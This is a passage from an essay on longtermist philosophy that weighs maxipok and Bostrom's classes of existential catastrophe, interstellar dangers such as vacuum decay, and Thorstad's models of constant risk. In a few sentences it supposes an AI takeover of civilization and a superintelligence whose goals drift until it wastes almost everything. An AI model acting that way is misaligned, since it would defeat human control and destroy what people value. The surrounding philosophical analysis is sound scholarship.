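Lock-in is not always bad. Permanently protecting basic rights, for example, might be very good. But lock-in could preserve a small flaw as easily as a large one, and a small flaw falls outside Bostrom's definition even if it is permanent.

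### The dispute over maxipok

The philosopher Nick Beckstead raised this problem in 2013. He agreed that the long-term future matters enormously, but argued that this was a reason to care about any lasting change in civilization's path, not only about preventing existential catastrophes. Values, laws and customs might also have lasting effects, as the American constitution has had so far. Extinction would be much worse than a slightly worse set of social norms, but that alone does not show that working to prevent extinction does more good than working to improve norms.

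Bostrom replied that many of these changes already counted as existential risks, because the term covers getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state. He accepted that the concept is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and that otherwise people would need a more complicated calculation. But he thought many sufficiently good civilizations might "over time asymptote to the optimal track", in which case small early differences would not matter much.

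*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, turns this reply into a thesis called Dichotomy, which holds that nearly all likely futures are either close to worthless or very good, and that nothing we do can change this pattern. If that is true, the main way to improve the long-term future is to make a very good future more likely, which is what maxipok recommends. MacAskill and Assadi reject or doubt all three arguments they consider for Dichotomy.

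Bostrom argues that decent civilizations converge on the best path. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an immortal dictator who controls everything. The dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments to keep from being persuaded. Great wealth might not lead to the best path either, since someone who has satisfied every selfish desire could spend the rest on endless temples to a favourite god.

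Value may also have a fairly low upper limit, which most surviving civilizations would come close to. A world of a hundred billion free and happy people does seem close to the best possible. But badness does not seem to have a similar limit, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Futures could then be bad to any degree, and there would be no reason to expect them to fall into just two groups. With around 10²² star systems within reach, even a tiny chance of the worst hell could make humanity's survival bad in expectation, which would hardly support maxipok.

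The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, so any future without it would be worth almost nothing by comparison. The evidence for this is thin. In one survey, over half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests that extremes of feeling may be limited too. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this argument, which seems right.

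They also have two general objections to Dichotomy. The first is that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If one group uses its share in the best possible way and everyone else wastes theirs, the future could be worth anything from almost nothing to almost everything, depending on how much that group controls. One reader pointed out in the paper's online discussion that dividing resources among a vast number of groups might have the opposite effect, because their differences would average out and most futures would be worth about the same. The objection is therefore strongest if a few large groups divide up space.

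The second objection is that we should be unsure whether Dichotomy is true, and averaging a two-peaked distribution of futures with more even ones leaves plenty of futures in the middle. The possibility that Dichotomy is true could still dominate the average if much more would be at stake in that case. But this requires comparing amounts of value between moral theories, which nobody has an agreed way to do, and the same reasoning would give even more weight to theories with still more extreme stakes.

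To show that following maxipok can lead to bad decisions, MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk but permanently make the future 5% less valuable, by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If an undamaged future is worth 1 and extinction 0, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Someone following maxipok would still choose the government, because a 5% loss is much too small to be an existential catastrophe.

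They split an action's effect into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do. The total effect is

(*P*<sub>new</sub> − *P*<sub>old</sub>) × *K*<sub>old</sub> + *P*<sub>new</sub> × (*K*<sub>new</sub> − *K*<sub>old</sub>).

The first term is the action's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact. For the world government, the existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05, so the total is −0.04. The example assumes that an authoritarian world government would never get worse. If the government had more than a 1% chance of leading to a flawed realization, maxipok would oppose it too.

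Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of anything less than an existential catastrophe will fade over time. MacAskill and Assadi answer that lock-in could preserve those effects, and that the defence would not support maxipok anyway. If only the survival of some civilization had lasting effects, preventing an AI takeover would no longer be a priority, because the AIs would probably carry on a civilization of their own. Forethought's essay adds that considering a takeover bad in the long run requires judging that the AIs' civilization would be worse than ours. Someone who makes that judgement has little reason to refuse similar ones about different futures run by people.

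MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses illustrative figures on which improving such futures could add a great deal of value. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, and that if we do, the future will on average be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every future in which we survive as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the average from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing all the risk.

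These figures are close to MacAskill's own views, but they measure the size of the two problems, not how much anyone can do about them. He considers this the strongest argument against his position and claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

An average of 10% could mean that one in ten surviving futures is excellent and the rest are nearly worthless. Most of the failures would then be existential catastrophes in Bostrom's sense, even if they happened after this century. The average could also mean that every surviving future is 10% as good as the best. These futures might still be existential catastrophes, because a tenth could well be the "small part" that makes a future dismal. Much of what MacAskill calls improving the future would then count as preventing flawed realizations, and maxipok would already recommend it.

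A critic in the online discussion defended maxipok in a similar way. He argued that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false, only more or less useful than the alternatives, and that a weaker version of Dichotomy is enough to make this one useful. Perhaps most outcomes that could be locked in and are worse than the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of the value. An even split of the universe between a good civilization and a wasteful one would be an exception, but maxipok could still guide many decisions.

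This is a reasonable defence of maxipok as a rule of thumb, but not of the stronger view that people who care about the long term should work only on existential risk. MacAskill and Assadi would have them consider any event where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. That covers much more, but it requires far finer judgements about which futures are better. Another reader noted that maxipok has a practical advantage here, because rival governments might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

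## Subsequent ruination and the risks that remain after a good start

Bostrom includes subsequent ruination mainly for completeness, and thinks it may be very unlikely. But the value of preventing the other three kinds of existential catastrophe depends on how likely subsequent ruination is, because a civilization that avoids them could still be ruined later.

### When the cause was there from the start

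An ephemeral realization also begins well, but it differs from subsequent ruination because the cause of its decay is already present when civilization matures.

Suppose a superintelligence with excellent goals runs a flourishing civilization for a million years, and then its goals drift until it wastes almost everything. A million good years are too few to make this a success. Whether it is ephemeral realization or subsequent ruination depends on how likely the drift was when civilization matured, and on whether anyone could have prevented it after that. If each round of self-improvement added small errors and nobody had the power to correct them, decay was coming from the start and the realization was ephemeral. If the AI regularly checked itself against protected copies of its original goals, and a freak accident corrupted every copy, the loss was subsequent ruination. The loss was also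 subsequent ruination if the AI lacked these checks at first and people could easily have added them but never did, because a flaw that people can feasibly fix is not irremediable.

Bostrom does not say how likely the decay has to be before it counts as part of the setup. This matters a lot over long periods, because even a small yearly risk can make decay almost certain. If the AI had a constant one-in-a-million chance of drifting each year, it would have a 63% chance of drifting within a million years and a 99.995% chance within ten million.

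### Bostrom's reasons for expecting little later risk

Bostrom gives four reasons for optimism. A disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilization with many self-sustaining colonies. Fewer dangerous technologies would be left to discover. Superintelligent planners would foresee threats better, and mature technology would let them act against most of these. Finally, if civilizations without a singleton are bound to decay, any civilization that has avoided flawed realization must already be able to solve its coordination problems.

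The last reason holds only if a civilization needs a singleton to thrive. If it doesn't, avoiding flawed realization shows little about how well it can coordinate. A group of independent star systems might do well for a very long time and still be unable to stop one of them from doing something catastrophic.

Technological maturity is a weaker reason to expect safety than it looks. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers whether there is some level of technology at which civilization would almost certainly be devastated, for instance because anyone with basic training in biology could kill millions. A mature civilization has survived such discoveries, but they remain dangerous. If it survived by restricting who could use them, the restrictions have to last as long as the civilization does.

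Bostrom acknowledges that foresight does not help against a danger that nobody can do anything about. The clearest candidate is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and if something tipped a small region into a more stable one, the change would destroy everything it reached. It would spread at the speed of light, so no warning could arrive before it. Bostrom discussed this in 2002 as a possible accident with a particle accelerator. He noted that it seemed impossible under the best current theories, and that cosmic rays already collide with far more energy than present accelerators can produce.

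### Dangers that cross between stars

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that dangers like vacuum decay turn space settlement from a protection into a threat. Other such dangers include self-replicating machines that hunt down civilizations, and "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Only one group among billions would have to release one of these, by accident or on purpose. Stone thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end enormous suffering. Even if each group is very unlikely to do it, the chance that at least one will approaches 100% given enough groups and enough time.

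Toby Ord replied with a simple model in which each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying its own civilization and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilization on every planet. Survivors can resettle the planets that fail, so civilization ends only if all the planets fail in the same century or one of them destroys the rest. The table applies these assumptions to different numbers of planets.

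| Settled planets | Chance per century that civilization ends |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

Risk is lowest at six planets. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily and calls the model overly simple, but the model shows that Bostrom's point about colonies holds only up to a certain size. With 100 billion settled star systems, each system's risk would have to be below one in ten trillion to keep the total risk to 1% per century. Ord suggests that most settlements might have to be incapable of causing such a disaster. For example, their inhabitants could live in virtual worlds, unable to affect anything outside them.

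Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote the analysis of lock-in discussed earlier, was less worried. He thought that an advanced civilization could probably spot and destroy hostile self-replicating machines before they became too powerful. He also leaned towards thinking that defenders would have the advantage in space, because a distant attacker has to aim a narrow beam or a fast projectile at a target that can keep moving unpredictably. Stone gave vacuum decay a 50% chance of being possible, but Finnveden pointed out that the survey behind this figure gave a much lower probability that anyone could trigger it. Stone answered that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything physics allows. That claim is too strong because, as Finnveden noted, physics can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one from the roughly 10⁵³ kilograms in the observable universe.

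Running away would not help much either. Two probes travelling in opposite directions at 70% of the speed of light separate at about 94% of it, so a signal or a disaster can still pass between them. Dan Keys, a reader, pointed this out after another reader suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would soon be out of each other's reach. The expansion of the universe would eventually isolate the probes, but only after billions of years.

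Stone's argument is therefore strongest for vacuum decay, and depends on an open question in physics. If someone can trigger vacuum decay, the remaining defence is to stop anyone from doing so. Several readers thought AI monitors could travel with the settlers and enforce the law. Stone also considers a network of superintelligences that watch the whole galaxy, but admits that it sounds authoritarian. It would also carry the same dangers as any other singleton.

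### Aliens and simulators

Bostrom thinks the main source of later risk may be an intelligent external adversary, either aliens or the "simulators" running our world if it is a computer simulation.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate when we might meet aliens. They model civilizations that expand steadily, visibly change the regions they control, and stop others like them from arising there. They use the timing of major steps in the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how the number of such civilizations grows, and they treat humanity's date as a typical time for one to appear. We see no such civilizations, but we probably would if they expanded slowly, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that they must expand at more than half the speed of light.

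On this model, if our descendants expand too, they could meet another expanding civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years. In the two scenarios that Hanson and colleagues report in detail, there is a 1% chance of a meeting within 19 million and 6 million years respectively. Expansion could take many billions of years, so losing everything at such an early meeting would count as ruination rather than the end of a successful run.

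In their model, Hanson and colleagues leave open whether civilizations fight or keep peaceful borders, though they mention that a civilization could trigger vacuum decay soon after it arose. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, doubts that distant civilizations would have much reason to fight, noting that Bolivia and Bhutan stay at peace partly because they have little to do with each other. This is somewhat reassuring about scattered human colonies, but less so about two civilizations expanding into the same space.

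The dates are uncertain. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, challenge the assumption that human evolution required several extremely improbable steps. They suggest that humans appeared late in Earth's habitable lifetime because the environment was not suitable earlier. They do not claim to have disproved the older view, but if they are right, the estimate loses much of its basis. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the inference from the empty sky, since machines might expand without visibly changing the regions they pass through. Hanson and colleagues accept that we cannot infer speed from the empty sky if the changes are too subtle for us to have noticed.

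The worry about simulators comes from an argument that Bostrom describes in the 2002 paper. If future civilizations run huge numbers of detailed simulations of their past, most minds like ours could be simulated, and we should take seriously the possibility that ours are. Whoever runs the simulation could then end it at any time, perhaps because of something we did. Bostrom's four reasons give little assurance against this, because colonies, planners and technology would all be part of the same simulation. Like an alien attack, a shutdown would count as subsequent ruination only if it came after a good maturity.

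### A risk to estimate rather than prevent

Bostrom says that in practice "we need not worry about subsequent ruination". We can affect what happens after maturity only by making sure that humanity reaches it in good condition, which means avoiding the other three classes of existential risk.

This is nearly true by definition, since anything we do now that reliably protects a mature civilization is part of its setup. So much of what worries Stone belongs under flawed realization. If humanity settled the galaxy with no way to stop any one group from destroying it, and nobody could fix this afterwards, the eventual disaster would result from the setup. Stone therefore wants to ban interstellar travel until people have worked out how to govern it.

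The probability of subsequent ruination still affects how much effort the other classes of risk deserve. Suppose a long and successful future is worth 100, and one that is ruined soon after maturity is worth nothing. Suppose also that a civilization will certainly die out unless it is saved, and will mature well if it is. Saving it is worth 90 if the chance of later ruin is 10%, but only 1 if the chance is 99%.

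### What a constant risk does to the future

The philosopher David Thorstad develops this point in *High risk, low reward*, using a model he credits to Ord. Each century that civilization survives has value *v*, and each century carries the same risk *r* of an existential catastrophe, after which there is no more value. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>*i*</sup>, so the expected value of the future is

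*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If people remove all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, every term is divided by (1 − *r*) and the total becomes *v*/*r*. The gain is *v*/*r* − *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals *v* whatever *r* is. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk adds *fv*. A higher risk means more danger to remove but less future to save, and the two effects cancel.

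| Risk per century | Expected value of the future | Gain from removing all of this century's risk | Chance of lasting a billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4*v* | *v* | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 999*v* | *v* | Practically zero |
| 1 in a million | About 1 million *v* | *v* | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | About 100 million *v* | *v* | 90% |

Thorstad treats every catastrophe as extinction. The gain from avoiding a catastrophe this century is the same if the catastrophe is instead a flawed realization, even one worse than nothing, as long as its total value does not depend on when it happens. This is because some catastrophe is certain eventually if the risk is constant, so avoiding one this century only postpones it.

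These results challenge what Thorstad calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. In this model, a high risk doesn't support the thesis, though people often argue for it on that basis. Growth in the value of later centuries supports it only if the risk is low. If the *n*th century is worth *n*² times as much as this one, removing a tenth of this century's risk adds 4.5*v* at a risk of 20% and about 50,000*v* at 0.2%. If every century is worth the same, cutting the risk by a tenth in this and all future centuries, starting from 20%, adds only five-ninths of *v*.

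In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's example of cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point. The example assumes that civilization then lasts a billion years, or ten million centuries. For civilization to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher, so the reduction is tiny only if later generations have already made the world extremely safe.

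### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk is high now but will soon become very low. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Bostrom's four reasons amount to a version of it in which the risk falls once civilization matures.

Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the astronomical value thesis, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% per century afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16*v* if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8*v* if it lasts ten, and 0.1*v* if it lasts fifty. Similarly, someone with a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend should do a great deal to survive until Monday, but someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might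 do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calls the hypothesis "probably false". *High risk, low reward* examines three arguments for it:

- **Humanity will become wiser.** Thorstad finds this too vague to justify such a large fall in risk. Uniting the world's countries, for example, would give a government that already represents 5% of humanity at most twenty times as many people to protect.
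- **Richer societies will spend more on safety.** The economic model behind this argument treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists blame new technology. It also assumes that societies spend their resources in the best possible way.
- **Space settlement will protect us.** It would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at one in ten thousand this century, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A few colonists on Mars would be little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

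These objections are persuasive, but they leave out the most important argument. AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under a single entity that can manage existential risks. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because it raises questions too difficult for one paper. But Bostrom's case for low later risk depends heavily on superintelligence, and an AI that could preserve institutions indefinitely is the most plausible way to keep risk low.

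If AI ended the perils within this century, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk would instead add *frv*/*r*<sub>later</sub>, where *r*<sub>later</sub> is the risk in each century afterwards. With a current risk of 20% and a later risk of one in 100 million, removing a tenth of the current risk adds 2 million *v*. In this case, a higher current risk does make reducing it more valuable, as the pessimists claimed.

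AI is also a large part of the present danger, and pessimists such as Ord attribute much of the risk to AI systems with the wrong goals. AI might remain dangerous even after a good start. Stone argues that a hostile superintelligence built in a distant star system could threaten even a civilization that has a good one of its own, particularly if the hostile one did not care about its own survival. An AI that protected civilization would also have to be extremely reliable, because a one-in-a-million chance of failure each century is far too high for it to last a billion years.

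Ord points out that a civilization can survive indefinitely only if its risk per century keeps shrinking by some constant fraction. If the risk started at 1% and halved every century, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be about 2%. A civilization that kept spreading to more independent star systems would have to reduce the risk in each one even faster.

Nobody knows whether AI will bring this kind of safety, but reducing risk today can be valuable without that certainty. Even a 1% chance of the one-century case above would make removing a tenth of the current risk worth about 20,000*v*. Thorstad's models show that the astronomical value thesis depends on very low risk in the distant future, but not that such a future is too improbable to matter. Someone who rejects the thesis because of this dependence also has to argue that lasting safety is extremely unlikely, or that small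 chances of enormous value should not decide what we do.
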